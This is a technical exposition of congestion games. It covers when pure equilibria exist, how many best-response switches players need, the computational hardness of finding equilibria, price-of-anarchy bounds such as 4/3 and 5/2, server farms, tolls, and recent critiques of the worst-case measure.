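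If each player uses one resource and crowding never lowers a cost, a pure equilibrium still exists. Milchtaich proves this by adding the players one at a time. Suppose the current players are in equilibrium and a newcomer joins her best resource. This can only hurt the players already using that resource. If one of them moves to another resource, the load on the old one returns to its earlier level and the load on the new one rises by one. So at every moment exactly one resource has one more user than it had before the newcomer came. A player who moves chooses her new resource when its load is at its highest and all the other loads are at their lowest, so she has no reason to move again before the next newcomer arrives. Each player therefore moves at most once per newcomer, and with $n$ players the whole procedure takes at most $n(n+1)/2$ moves.

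If all the players are present from the start, however, switching can go on forever. Milchtaich's example has three users and three servers, A, B and C. Each user has a favourite server, a fallback and a third server that she would never use. The costs given here preserve his ranking of the options. A user's favourite costs her 1 if she is alone there and 4 if she shares it with one other user. Her fallback costs her 2 if she is alone and 3 if she shares it with one other user. User 1's favourite is C and her fallback is B, user 2's are A and C, and user 3's are B and A.

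| Users on A | Users on B | Users on C | Next switch | Change in her cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 1 | – | User 1 to C | 2 to 1 |
| 2, 3 | – | 1 | User 2 to C | 4 to 3 |
| 3 | – | 1, 2 | User 3 to B | 2 to 1 |
| – | 3 | 1, 2 | User 1 to B | 4 to 3 |
| – | 1, 3 | 2 | User 2 to A | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | – | User 3 to A | 4 to 3 |

The last switch restores the first row. Every switch is the best available to the user who makes it, so this game has no potential of any kind. The game still has an equilibrium in which all three users have their favourites and each has a cost of 1.

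The cycle depends on the order of the switches. If user 3 moves instead of user 2 in the second row, she takes server B and everyone has her favourite. Milchtaich proved that, with $n$ players and $r$ resources, some sequence of at most $r\,n(n+1)/2$ best-response switches leads from any outcome to an equilibrium. If the next player to switch is chosen at random, the players therefore reach an equilibrium with probability one, although the proof gives no reason to expect them to reach it quickly.

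### Players of different sizes

In a weighted congestion game, a player of size $w$ adds $w$ to the load, as a lorry might count for three cars. If each player uses one resource and all users of a resource have the same cost, players who switch only to lower their own costs still stop switching eventually. Milchtaich (2009) explains why in *Weighted Congestion Games With Separable Preferences*. A switch raises costs only for the players already on the new resource, and their new cost is the same as the switching player's, which is lower than her old cost. If all the players' costs are listed from highest to lowest, each switch makes the list smaller in dictionary order, so no list can recur. This result covers users with different amounts of work who choose a server by its average delay, provided each user sends all her jobs to the same server.

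A congestion game may have no pure equilibrium if its players differ in both size and taste. Milchtaich's 1996 paper gives an example with players of sizes 1, 2 and 3, who each choose between a common resource and one alternative. The costs are set so that player 1 wants the common resource only when player 3 is not using it, player 2 wants it only when player 1 is not using it, and player 3 wants it only when player 2 is not using it. If player 1 uses the resource, player 2 stays away, so player 3 uses it, and player 1 then prefers to leave. If player 1 stays away, player 2 uses it, so player 3 stays away, and player 1 then prefers to return. When sizes differ, there may be no pure equilibrium even if the players disagree only about fixed charges. Milchtaich's 2009 paper constructs such a game with eight players and five resources.

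When players use several resources each, differences in size alone can prevent a stable outcome from existing, as in Roughgarden's network with one player of size 1 and one of size 2. Rosenthal's proof treats the player who switches as the last to arrive, which is valid only if the order of arrival doesn't affect the potential. Suppose players of sizes 1 and 2 share a resource with cost $x^2$ at load $x$, and each adds to the potential her size times the cost when she arrives. The total is $1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 9 = 19$ if the smaller player arrives first and $2 \cdot 4 + 1 \cdot 9 = 17$ if the larger one does. With a cost of $x$ instead of $x^2$, both orders give 7.

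The order never matters for affine costs, which have the form $ax + b$. If players of sizes $w_1, w_2, \dots$ arrive at a resource and bring its load to $L$, their contributions add up to

$$\frac{a}{2}\Big(L^2 + \sum_i w_i^2\Big) + bL$$

whatever the order. When a player switches, the potential changes by her size times the change in her cost, so it still falls whenever she gains.

One other family of costs works, with the form $a e^{\phi x} + b$. Here each player contributes the cost she meets times $1 - e^{-\phi w_i}$ instead of times her size. If her arrival raises the load from $x - w_i$ to $x$, the exponential part of her contribution is

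$$a\,(1 - e^{-\phi w_i})\,e^{\phi x} = a\,\big(e^{\phi x} - e^{\phi (x - w_i)}\big)$$

The terms from successive arrivals cancel, leaving only the term for the final load. A player's multiplier must be the same on every resource, so all resources must have the same $\phi$.

In *Congestion Games with Variable Demands* (2011), Harks and Klimm report from their earlier work that a set of cost functions guarantees a pure equilibrium in every weighted game only if all of them are affine, or all of them are exponential with a common $\phi$. In *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games* (2008), Dunkel and Schulz proved that it is NP-hard to determine whether a given weighted network game has a pure equilibrium. A fast method for doing so would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

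Harks and Klimm study players who also decide how much to send, as when an internet user sends less over a congested link. If players pay in proportion to what they send, affine costs still guarantee an equilibrium. Exponential costs guarantee one only without the constant $b$, and even then players may keep making sizeable improvements forever. If everyone on a resource pays the same charge regardless of how much they send, a game may have no pure equilibrium even with affine costs.

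### Resources that get cheaper when shared

Sharing can also save money. If switching on a server costs $B$ and its $n$ users split the bill equally, each pays $B/n$, so every newcomer lowers what the others pay. Rosenthal's theorem still applies, because its proof works for any cost function of the number of users.

Feldman and Tamir, in *Convergence of Best-Response Dynamics in Games with Conflicting Congestion Effects*, study servers that have both effects, with a cost per user of

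$$c(x) = x + \frac{B}{x}$$

when $x$ users with equal jobs share a server. The cost falls until the load reaches about $\sqrt{B}$ and rises after that. The number of servers is unlimited, so a user can always start a new one.

Suppose there are six users and $B = 9$. A user alone pays 10, and each user pays 6.5 when two share, 6 when three share, 6.25 when four share and 7.5 when all six share. Two servers with three users each form an equilibrium, with a social cost of 36. All six on one server also form an equilibrium, with a social cost of 45, because a user who left alone would pay 10. Everyone would pay less if three of them moved to another server together. Even if only two moved together, they would pay 6.5 each, and a third would then gain by following them. The potential is 45 when the users split evenly and 43.05 when they all share one server, so a planner who minimised it would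 choose the equilibrium with the higher social cost.

Unequal job lengths cause problems here too. If users split the switch-on cost in proportion to the lengths of their jobs, best-response switching may never end, and if they split it equally, a pure equilibrium may not exist. Ofer and Tamir's *Resource Allocation Games with Multiple Resource Classes* considers servers that stream films to users whose jobs are equal in size. Everyone on a server adds to its load, but only those watching the same film share the cost of storing it there. This game has an exact potential even though users want different films.

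### How many switches it takes

An equilibrium describes players' behavior only if they can reach it in reasonable time. When each player uses one resource, $n$ players sharing $m$ resources can do so within $mn^2$ switches, whatever the cost functions. Feldman and Tamir cite this bound from Ieong and colleagues.

A resource has a cost for each load from 1 to $n$, so the game contains at most $mn$ different costs. The argument ranks these from lowest to highest and replaces each cost with its rank. Each player uses one resource and so compares one cost with another, which means her preferences stay the same. With ranks as costs, the potential is a sum of $n$ whole numbers, none greater than $mn$, so it is at most $mn^2$, and each improving switch lowers it by at least 1. For the four users and five servers in the earlier example, the bound is 80 switches, although four are enough.

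Tighter bounds exist for particular servers. If a server's cost is simply its load and all jobs are equal, users settle after at most $n$ best-response switches. If users also share a switch-on cost, Feldman and Tamir found that some sequences take longer than any fixed multiple of $n$, but none takes more than $n^2$ switches. The limit drops to about $1.5n$ if the next user to switch is always the one with the highest cost among those who can gain. On Ofer and Tamir's film servers, the number of switches before users settle grows at most as the fourth power of the number of users.

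Replacing costs with ranks fails when players use several resources, because players then compare sums of costs, and ranks do not preserve the order of sums. A cruder bound still applies if costs are moderate whole numbers. In a network of 20 roads and 100 drivers, where no road takes more than 60 minutes and every delay is a whole number of minutes, the potential is at most $20 \times 100 \times 60 = 120{,}000$. Each improving switch lowers the potential by at least one minute, so there can be at most 120,000 such switches. A much longer sequence requires costs on very different scales, so that a very large potential can fall in small steps.

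### Why pure equilibria can be hard to find

Fabrikant and colleagues proved that in some congestion games, even the shortest sequence of improving switches from a certain starting point to any equilibrium is exponentially long, so enlarging the game a little can multiply the number of switches needed. Choosing more cleverly who moves next can't avoid this.

An algorithm can also find an equilibrium without simulating the players' switches. Fabrikant and colleagues give one for networks where all drivers have the same origin and destination, and delays never fall as traffic grows. They replace each road with $n$ parallel lanes that hold one car each and have delays $c_r(1)$, $c_r(2)$ and so on. The way to send $n$ cars through this network with the least total delay fills each road's faster lanes first, so its total delay equals the potential of the original game. Standard methods find this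 flow in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For the three drivers travelling from S to T, such a method would find the outcome with potential 15 directly.

No such shortcut is known for drivers with different origins and destinations. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that finding a pure equilibrium in this case is PLS-complete. PLS, or polynomial local search, is the class of problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve, where checking for an improvement is easy. Every such problem has an answer, because one can keep making improvements until none remain, but that may take too long. A fast method for any PLS-complete problem would give one for every problem in the class.

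In their simplest construction, each player joins one of two teams, and certain trios of players have a penalty $w$, which all three incur if they are on the same team. Each trio has one resource for each team, with a cost of zero for one or two users and $w$ for three. The potential is the total of the penalties in force, counted once per trio. A pure equilibrium is a division into teams that no single player can improve by switching teams, and computer scientists already knew that finding one is PLS-complete. Turning the construction into a road network took much more work, because drivers can combine pieces of different routes in ways that don't correspond to any division into teams.

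The result limits every learning rule that players could follow, not only selfish switching. If some rule led players to a pure equilibrium of every congestion game in a polynomial number of rounds, with modest computation in each round, one computer could simulate all the players and solve every problem in PLS quickly. Unless all of PLS is easy, any rule must therefore apply to a narrower class of games, reach something weaker than a pure equilibrium, or sometimes take very long. The theorem concerns the worst case, and equilibria may be much easier to find in a typical road network.

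Even approximate equilibria can be hard to find. In *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* (2008), Skopalik and Vöcking assume that a player switches only if doing so cuts her cost by at least a factor of $\alpha$. Finding an outcome where no player switches is still PLS-complete for any fixed $\alpha$. Their games require costs that grow faster than linearly. When costs are affine, polynomial-time algorithms can find constant-factor approximate equilibria, even if players differ in size, according to Fotakis, Kandiros and colleagues in *Node Max-Cut and Computing Equilibria in Linear Weighted Congestion Games*.

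An absolute tolerance is much easier to satisfy than a relative one. If the 100 drivers ignore any gain of less than a minute, they stop within 120,000 switches even when delays are not whole numbers. A driver with a one-minute trip might then keep her route even though switching would halve her time, because she would save only 30 seconds. That outcome would not be stable under Skopalik and Vöcking's definition for any $\alpha$ up to 2.

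### Mixed equilibria

Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one, so finding any mixed equilibrium can't be harder than finding a pure one, and it might be easier. Michou and colleagues extend the potential to mixed strategies by taking its expected value. When two users toss coins to choose between two identical servers, the expected potential is 2.5, compared with 2 when they take different servers. Neither user can lower it by changing only their own probabilities, so the coin tosses are an equilibrium even though the potential is not at its minimum. An algorithm could look for mixed equilibria like this one, which a search over pure choices would miss.

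Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that this freedom does not make the general problem easy. Finding a mixed equilibrium is complete for the class CLS (continuous local search), which means it is as hard as any problem in that class. CLS contains the problems that belong to both PLS and PPAD. Problems in PPAD have solutions because a continuous function must map some point to itself, and finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game is PPAD-complete. A congestion game is guaranteed an equilibrium both by this argument and by the local search argument behind PLS.

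The evidence that CLS problems are hard is somewhat weaker than for PLS, since CLS is the smaller class and a fast method for it would solve fewer problems. But some standard assumptions in cryptography imply that CLS contains hard problems, so the evidence is still considerable.

In Babichenko and Rubinstein's games, the basic interactions involve five players, and a player's resources need not form a route. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) showed in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* that finding an exact equilibrium remains CLS-complete in road networks, where each player chooses a route between her own two points. This holds even when the delay on each road is proportional to the number of drivers on it, which is the simplest kind of rising cost.

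The hardness result matters for learning rules that seek an exact equilibrium. Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that finding a mixed equilibrium is equivalent to finding, to a very large number of digits, a point where gradient descent on a smooth function would stop. Gradient descent reaches a rough answer quickly, in a number of steps that is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ for an error of $\varepsilon$. If that number grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, each further decimal digit takes a hundred times as many steps as the one before. The hardness result is compatible with such methods, but unless every problem in CLS is easy, it rules out a rule that adds digits at a steady pace in every congestion game.

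## How much self-interested use wastes, 1999 to 2026

In the four-user server game, the only stable outcome costs 16 in total and the best outcome costs 13. Researchers measure such waste by the price of anarchy, the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. In this game it is 16/13, or about 1.23.

The price of anarchy is measured at the worst equilibrium, which matters when a game has several. In the tied version of the server game, the equilibria cost 13 and 16 and the best split costs 12, so the price of anarchy is 16/12, or 4/3. The same ratio for the best equilibrium, known as the price of stability, is 13/12. An upper bound on the price of anarchy holds at every equilibrium, so it can be applied without predicting which one the players will reach.

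### The busiest link

*Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) proposed this ratio to measure what a network loses when nobody coordinates its users. Earlier researchers had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, which players may need some coordination to find. In the 1999 model, users send traffic over $m$ identical parallel links, and the delay on a link equals the total traffic on it. Social cost is the expected load on the busiest link, not the sum of the users' costs.

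Suppose two users each send one unit of traffic over one of two links and, as in the earlier coin-toss equilibrium, each chooses at random. Half the time they choose the same link, which then carries 2 units. Otherwise each link carries 1, so the expected maximum load is 1.5. If they always took different links, the maximum would be 1. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that in any equilibrium on two identical links, the expected maximum is at most 3/2 times the lowest possible maximum, however many users there are and however much traffic each sends. If one link is faster, the ratio can reach about 1.618.

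The loss grows with the number of links. When $m$ users choose at random among $m$ links, the expected load on the busiest link is of the order of $\log m/\log\log m$. For a thousand users and a thousand links it is about 5.5, even though the users could be spread one per link. Czumaj and Vöcking (2002) proved in *Tight bounds for worst-case equilibria* that when the links may also differ in speed, the worst ratio between an equilibrium and the optimum grows in proportion to $\log m/\log\log\log m$.

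For the same thousand users, the waste is much smaller when measured by the sum of costs. Each user shares her link with 0.999 others on average, so her expected cost is 1.999 instead of 1, and the ratio never exceeds 2 as more users and links are added. A few unlucky users determine the load on the busiest link but hardly affect the total. Most later work uses the total.

### The 4/3 bound for nonatomic games

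In 2002 Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that the price of anarchy in a nonatomic game with affine costs is at most 4/3, whatever the size or shape of the network. A shorter proof, which other researchers found later, compares the equilibrium loads $x_r$ with the loads $y_r$ in the best outcome. At equilibrium everyone already has a cheapest route. Sending the traffic along the best pattern while holding every cost at its equilibrium level therefore cannot lower the total:

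$$\sum_r x_r\,c_r(x_r) \;\le\; \sum_r y_r\,c_r(x_r)$$

For an affine cost $c(x) = ax + b$, each term on the right satisfies

$$y\,c(x) \;\le\; y\,c(y) + \tfrac14\,x\,c(x)$$

because $xy - y^2$ is never more than $x^2/4$. Write $C$ for the social cost at equilibrium and $C^*$ for the lowest possible one. Adding up over the resources gives $C \le C^* + C/4$, so $C$ is at most $\tfrac43 C^*$.

The quantity $xy - y^2$ equals $x^2/4$ exactly when $y$ is half of $x$. This holds on Pigou's narrow road, which carries all the traffic at equilibrium and half of it at the optimum, so no network with affine costs wastes more than his two roads. In the Braess network with 4,000 drivers, journeys take 80 minutes at equilibrium and an average of 64.7 at the optimum, a ratio of 1.24.

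### The 5/2 bound for atomic games

The waste can be greater in atomic games, where each player changes the load. In 2005, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games* that the price of anarchy of atomic games with affine costs is at most 5/2, and that some games reach this bound. Baruch Awerbuch, Yossi Azar and Amir Epstein independently proved the same result that year.

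Again let $x_r$ be the equilibrium loads and $y_r$ the loads in the best outcome. Suppose a player considers switching, alone, to the strategy she has in the best outcome. She would find at most $x_r + 1$ users on each of its resources, counting herself, and at equilibrium the switch cannot lower her cost. Exactly $y_r$ players have resource $r$ in their best-outcome strategy. Adding up over all players therefore gives

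$$\sum_r x_r\,c_r(x_r) \;\le\; \sum_r y_r\,c_r(x_r + 1)$$

The only change from the nonatomic case is the extra 1. To deal with it, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias used an inequality that holds for all whole numbers $y$ and $z$ from zero up:

$$y(z+1) \;\le\; \tfrac53\,y^2 + \tfrac13\,z^2$$

If $y = 0$ this is obvious. If $y = 1$, the right side minus the left is $(z-1)(z-2)/3$, which is negative only between 1 and 2, where there are no whole numbers. For larger $y$ the right side is always greater. Applying the inequality to every resource, with $x_r$ as $z$, gives

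$$C \;\le\; \tfrac53\,C^* + \tfrac13\,C$$

and so $C \le \tfrac52 C^*$. The constant parts of the costs cause no trouble, because $b\,y$ is at most $\tfrac53 b\,y$ when $b$ is not negative.

The two sides of the inequality are equal when $y = 1$ and $z$ is 1 or 2. A game that reaches 5/2 therefore needs resources with one user each in the best outcome and one or two at the equilibrium. Three players and six resources are enough to build such a game. The cost of a resource to each of its users equals its number of users.

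| Player | Short strategy | Long strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $u_1, v_1$ | $u_2, v_2, v_3$ |
| 2 | $u_2, v_2$ | $u_3, v_3, v_1$ |
| 3 | $u_3, v_3$ | $u_1, v_1, v_2$ |

If all three players use their short strategies, nobody shares anything and each has a cost of 2. If all three use their long strategies, every $u$ has one user and every $v$ has two, so each player's cost is $1 + 2 + 2 = 5$. If one player alone switched back to her short strategy, she would be the second user of a $u$ and the third user of a $v$, so her cost would still be 5. The long strategies are therefore an equilibrium, with 5/2 times the lowest cost.

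With only two players, the worst ratio is 2, according to de Jong and Uetz. Suppose two users each have a nearby server, whose cost to each user equals the number of people using it, and each can reach the other's server over a private link that adds a cost of 1. If each uses the other's server, both have a cost of 2. A user who switched back alone would have to share her nearby server, so her cost would still be 2. Both may therefore stay where they are, even though each would have a cost of only 1 if both switched.

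Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, proved that with linear costs the best equilibrium costs at most 1.6 times the optimum, and found games where it costs about 1.577 times the optimum. The price of anarchy also depends on how social cost is measured. If social cost is the highest cost to any player, and players have different strategies available, the price of anarchy grows as the square root of the number of players.

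Steeper costs separate the two kinds of game much further. The table gives the worst ratios for costs that are polynomials with nonnegative coefficients.

| Highest power of the load | Nonatomic games | Atomic games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 9.58 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 268 |

With a fourth-power cost, a second user multiplies a resource's cost by sixteen. Players can therefore be stuck in a bad equilibrium because whoever switched first would face an enormous cost. One more car among thousands barely changes the cost. Two parallel roads are enough to reach the nonatomic figures, but reaching the atomic figures requires overlapping strategies like those of the three players above.

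### Why the bound survives without an equilibrium

All these bounds would matter little if they held only at equilibrium and players rarely reached one. The hardness results give some reason to doubt that players do reach equilibrium, but in 2009 Roughgarden showed that for many games the bounds do not depend on it. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives the full account.

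His starting point is that the proof of 5/2 uses the equilibrium only once, to establish that no player would gain by switching to one particular fixed strategy. The rest holds for any outcome. Take any outcomes $s$ and $t$, and let $D_i$ be what player $i$ would pay if she alone switched from $s$ to her strategy in $t$. Roughgarden calls a game $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if these costs always satisfy

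$$\sum_i D_i \;\le\; \lambda\,C(t) + \mu\,C(s)$$

where $C(s)$ and $C(t)$ are the social costs of the two outcomes. The price of anarchy of a smooth game with $\mu < 1$ is at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$. Games with affine costs are smooth with $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$.

Now let players repeat the game for $T$ rounds without ever settling. A player's regret is how much more she paid in total than her best single strategy would have cost against the same play by others. Her total is therefore at most what her strategy in the best outcome would have cost her over those rounds, plus her regret. Adding this up over players, and applying the smoothness inequality in each round, gives

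$$\text{average social cost} \;\le\; \tfrac52\,C^* + \tfrac32\cdot\frac{\text{total regret of all players}}{T}$$

If the players' total regret per round is 1% of the lowest social cost, the average social cost is at most 2.515 times that minimum. This bound holds for any players with low regret, even if their choices never settle. The next section explains how simple learning rules achieve low regret.

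Roughgarden proved that this generality does not weaken the bound for congestion games. For any set of nonnegative costs that never fall with load, the best smoothness bound equals the worst ratio of pure equilibrium cost to optimal cost among games with those costs. This equality holds for the class as a whole, but it can fail when strategies are restricted. If all players choose one link from the same parallel links with affine costs, pure equilibria cost at most 4/3 of the optimum. But if two users each toss a coin to choose between two identical servers, their expected total cost is 3 instead of 2, a ratio of 3/2, which exceeds 4/3.

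Smoothness also makes the very long switching sequences in some congestion games less of a problem. If the player with the most to gain always moves next, all but a polynomial number of the outcomes along the way have a total cost only slightly above the smoothness bound, if at all. The total cost can therefore be acceptable during nearly all of such a sequence.

The bound weakens gradually when equilibria are only approximate. If no player can cut her cost by more than a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost for affine costs is at most $5(1+\varepsilon)/(2-\varepsilon)$, or about 2.9 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. An equilibrium also costs no more than the best outcome for a game with two copies of every player, which helps in judging whether control is worthwhile.

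### Server farms and radio channels

Polynomial costs are always finite, but the delay at a queue grows without limit as the arrival rate approaches the service rate. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou had listed such delays among their open problems.

Take $k$ servers with service rates $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$, all in use, and a continuous stream of jobs. Let $S$ be the total spare capacity, which the servers share equally at equilibrium and in proportion to the square roots of their speeds at the optimum. Putting these two splits into the delay formula gives

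$$\frac{\text{cost at equilibrium}}{\text{lowest cost}} = \frac{k\,\big(\sum_i \mu_i - S\big)}{\big(\sum_i \sqrt{\mu_i}\big)^2 - kS}$$

If all servers are equally fast, the ratio is 1 and self-interest wastes nothing. The loss comes from differences in speed. Suppose one server handles 100 jobs a minute, another handles 1, and 99 arrive each minute. At equilibrium, all of them go to the fast server and take a minute each, the same time a job would take on the idle slow server. At the optimum, fewer than one job in a hundred goes to the slow server. Those jobs take five and a half minutes, but the average over all jobs falls to 35 seconds, so the ratio is 1.69.

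With nine slow servers that each handle one job a minute, a fast one that handles 10,000, and 9,999 arrivals a minute, the ratio is about 8.5. Moshe Haviv and Tim Roughgarden proved in 2007 that the ratio never exceeds the number of servers but can get arbitrarily close to it. So no single constant bounds the ratio for all server farms, whereas 4/3 bounds it for all road networks with affine costs. The extreme cases require a very fast server running close to its limit beside very slow ones, so an operator can avoid them by buying similar machines.

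If users are few and large, the waste has no upper bound, even with two servers. Suppose two servers can each handle 10 jobs a minute, and two users each send 4.9 jobs a minute to a single server of their choice. If they choose different servers, their jobs take about 12 seconds. If they choose the same one, their jobs take 5 minutes. It is an equilibrium for each user to choose by tossing a coin, and the average delay is then over two and a half minutes, or 13 times the optimum. As each user's rate approaches 5 jobs a minute, this ratio grows without limit, although the users together never need more than half the total capacity. In *Selfish Traffic Allocation for Server Farms* (2002), Artur Czumaj, Piotr Krysta and Berthold Vöcking concluded that queues which accept every request cannot guarantee a reasonable delay under self-interested use, whereas servers that reject requests when overloaded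 can come close to the optimum.

Differences between users can have a similar effect when users share a reward. *Price of Anarchy of Wireless Congestion Games*, by Law, Huang and Liu, studies radio users who each choose one channel and get a share of it, which is worth more to some users than to others. Say ten users split a channel equally, and one of them could send 10 units of data on it alone but only 1 on any other channel. The other nine send very little anywhere but also prefer this channel. Her tenth of the channel lets her send 1 unit, so she has no reason to leave, and nearly nine tenths of the possible traffic is lost. In the general version of this game, where any user may value any channel differently, they found that the worst equilibrium has everyone on one channel. Nothing is lost if users and channels are identical and there are at least as many channels as users.

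### Taxes in atomic games

Marginal-cost tolls remove all the waste in a nonatomic game. They also worked for the four users, but they can fail in atomic games, as the three-player game shows.

In a variant of that game, each $v$ costs each user twice its load and the $u$ resources are unchanged. Without tolls, the short strategy has the lower cost for every player whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is the best outcome, at a cost of 3 each. A toll equal to the extra cost each user imposes on the others raises the cost per user of a $u$ with $n$ users to $2n-1$, and that of a $v$ to $4n-2$. If all three players use their long strategies, each has a cost of $1 + 6 + 6 = 13$, and switching alone to the short strategy would also cost $3 + 10 = 13$. The toll has therefore created a second equilibrium, in which each player's cost before tolls is 9. That is three times the optimum,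 a higher ratio than any game with affine costs can reach without tolls.

The toll makes the best outcome an equilibrium, because the potential of the tolled game equals the social cost. But players stop at any outcome where no player can lower the potential by switching alone, and some of those outcomes have a high social cost.

A fixed charge does better. For an affine cost $a_r x + b_r$, charge each user $a_r y_r$, where $y_r$ is the load in the best outcome. This is the nonatomic marginal-cost toll at the best load, and it stays the same when the actual load changes. Adding it to both sides of the equilibrium inequality and moving the tolls to the right gives

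$$C \;\le\; \sum_r \big[\,a_r y_r(x_r+1) + b_r y_r + a_r y_r(y_r - x_r)\,\big] = \sum_r \big[\,a_r y_r^2 + a_r y_r + b_r y_r\,\big]$$

The equilibrium loads cancel. Since $y_r$ is a whole number, $a_r y_r$ is at most $a_r y_r^2$, so $C$ is at most $2C^*$. The charge lowers the worst ratio from 5/2 to 2. In the altered three-player game it also removes the bad equilibrium, because a player using a long strategy then has a cost of 14, which switching to the short one would reduce to 11.

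But the authority needs to know the best loads, and finding them can be as hard as the problems that make equilibria hard to find. Dario Paccagnan and Martin Gairing's *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve the Optimal Approximation* (2021) resolved this by showing how to compute, in polynomial time, taxes that guarantee a ratio of 2 for affine costs. It also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio, even by dictating every player's choice, unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. So in the worst case, an authority with limited computing power gains nothing from giving orders instead of setting taxes.

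A local toll is a tax that depends only on the cost function of the resource it applies to, so a road authority can set it without knowing who travels where. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, report that local tolls give guarantees similar to those of tolls based on the whole system, but that even the best ones leave some equilibria far from the optimum.

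### How typical the worst case is

In the three-player game that reaches 5/2, each player's cost is 5 whether she stays or switches. Hill and colleagues proved a general version of this result for pure equilibria of atomic games in which costs are convex and never fall with load, with or without local tolls. In any such game that reaches the worst ratio for its class, every player is indifferent between her equilibrium choice and her choice in the best outcome.

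A small extension of the proof of 5/2 shows why a firmer preference rules out the worst case. Let $m$ be the total extra cost that players would face if each considered switching alone to her best-outcome strategy, as a fraction of the social cost at equilibrium. The left side of the equilibrium inequality then grows from $C$ to $(1+m)C$, and for affine costs without tolls

$$\frac{C}{C^*} \;\le\; \frac{5}{2+3m}$$

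If switching would raise costs by 10% on average, the ratio is at most 2.17 instead of 2.5. Hill and colleagues use a computer to find tighter limits for some classes of costs.

Indifferent players may switch strategies at any time, and once one of the three switches to her short strategy, each of the others can save 2 by following. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this instability for the standard games that attain 5/2. In the three-player game, the bad equilibrium has the highest potential of any outcome, 12 compared with 6 for the best one. Players whose learning steadily lowers the potential will therefore move away from it unless they start exactly there. The argument assumes smooth, gradual learning and covers the textbook examples, not every wasteful equilibrium. The shared-server equilibrium wastes less,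 at 16/13, but it is stable because each of the four users strictly prefers the shared server whatever the others do.

In the same paper, Piliouras and colleagues also challenge a condition of the 5/2 proof, which requires costs of the form $ax + b$ with $b$ not negative. This condition prevents an empty road from having a negative travel time, but a resource's cost matters only when someone uses it. They describe a machine that needs a second to set up between tasks. The first task takes 1 second and each further one adds 2, so the cost is $2x - 1$. This cost is positive and rising for every possible load, but the 5/2 bound does not apply to it. Roughgarden's method gives a worst ratio of 13/3 for games in which every resource has this cost.

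Once such costs may be as steep as one likes, the ratio has no limit. Two users and three resources suffice:

- Servers P and Q each cost 1 for a single user and 1,000 each for two.
- A gateway costs 1 for a single user and 99 each for two.
- User 1 can take P through the gateway, or Q directly. User 2 can take Q through the gateway, or P directly.

If both users go directly, each has a cost of 1. If both use the gateway, each has a cost of $1 + 99 = 100$, and a user who switched alone would share a server and have a cost of 1,000. The bad equilibrium therefore has a hundred times the cost of the optimum, and neither user is close to indifferent. Both costs are straight lines in the number of users $x$: $999x - 998$ for the servers and $98x - 97$ for the gateway. Piliouras and colleagues prove that the ratio can also grow without limit when slopes are tiny, if players randomise.

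They take this as evidence that the ratio is a poor measure, because it depends on what counts as a cost. If each user in the example also paid a fixed 1,000 for a subscription, nobody's incentives would change, but the ratio would fall from 100 to 1.1. The criticism is fair, and it applies to low ratios as much as to high ones. A ratio is informative only when the costs have a natural zero, as travel times do. Otherwise the difference between the two totals is a safer measure.

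Real drivers also accept routes slightly slower than the fastest. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, study nonatomic games with polynomial costs in which each driver accepts any route that takes at most $1+\varepsilon$ times as long as the fastest. They compare the total cost with that of an exact equilibrium rather than with the optimum.

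Their example is ten copies of Pigou's two roads joined end to end. At the exact equilibrium, everyone takes the narrow road every time, and the trip takes 10 hours. If each driver instead takes the wide road once, with a tenth of the traffic on it at each stage, every narrow road takes 0.9 hours and every trip takes $9 \times 0.9 + 1 = 9.1$ hours. The fastest route, which uses only narrow roads, then takes 9 hours. By accepting a route about 1% slower than the fastest, every driver saves 9% compared with the exact equilibrium.

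Cheng and Jiang proved that, for costs of degree $d$ and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, the total cost can fall or rise by a fraction of up to about $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$. With affine costs, a 1% tolerance can change the total by about 10% in either direction. The effect is smaller in series-parallel networks, which consist of pieces joined end to end or side by side and cannot contain Braess's connecting link. There the total can rise by at most $\varepsilon$ and fall by about $h\varepsilon$, where $h$ is the number of roads in the longest route. A navigation app could use drivers' tolerance to reduce congestion, but without guidance that tolerance can make traffic worse.

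How much a network wastes also depends on how many people use it. If the total traffic in Pigou's example is $D$ instead of 1, the ratio changes as follows.

| Total traffic $D$ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium cost divided by lowest cost | 1 | 1.13 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.05 |

In light traffic, all drivers choose the narrow road, which is also the best assignment, so nothing is wasted. In heavy traffic, most drivers use the wide road whether they choose their own routes or are assigned them, so the proportion wasted is small. The ratio reaches 4/3 only at $D = 1$, the point at which drivers are about to start using the wide road.

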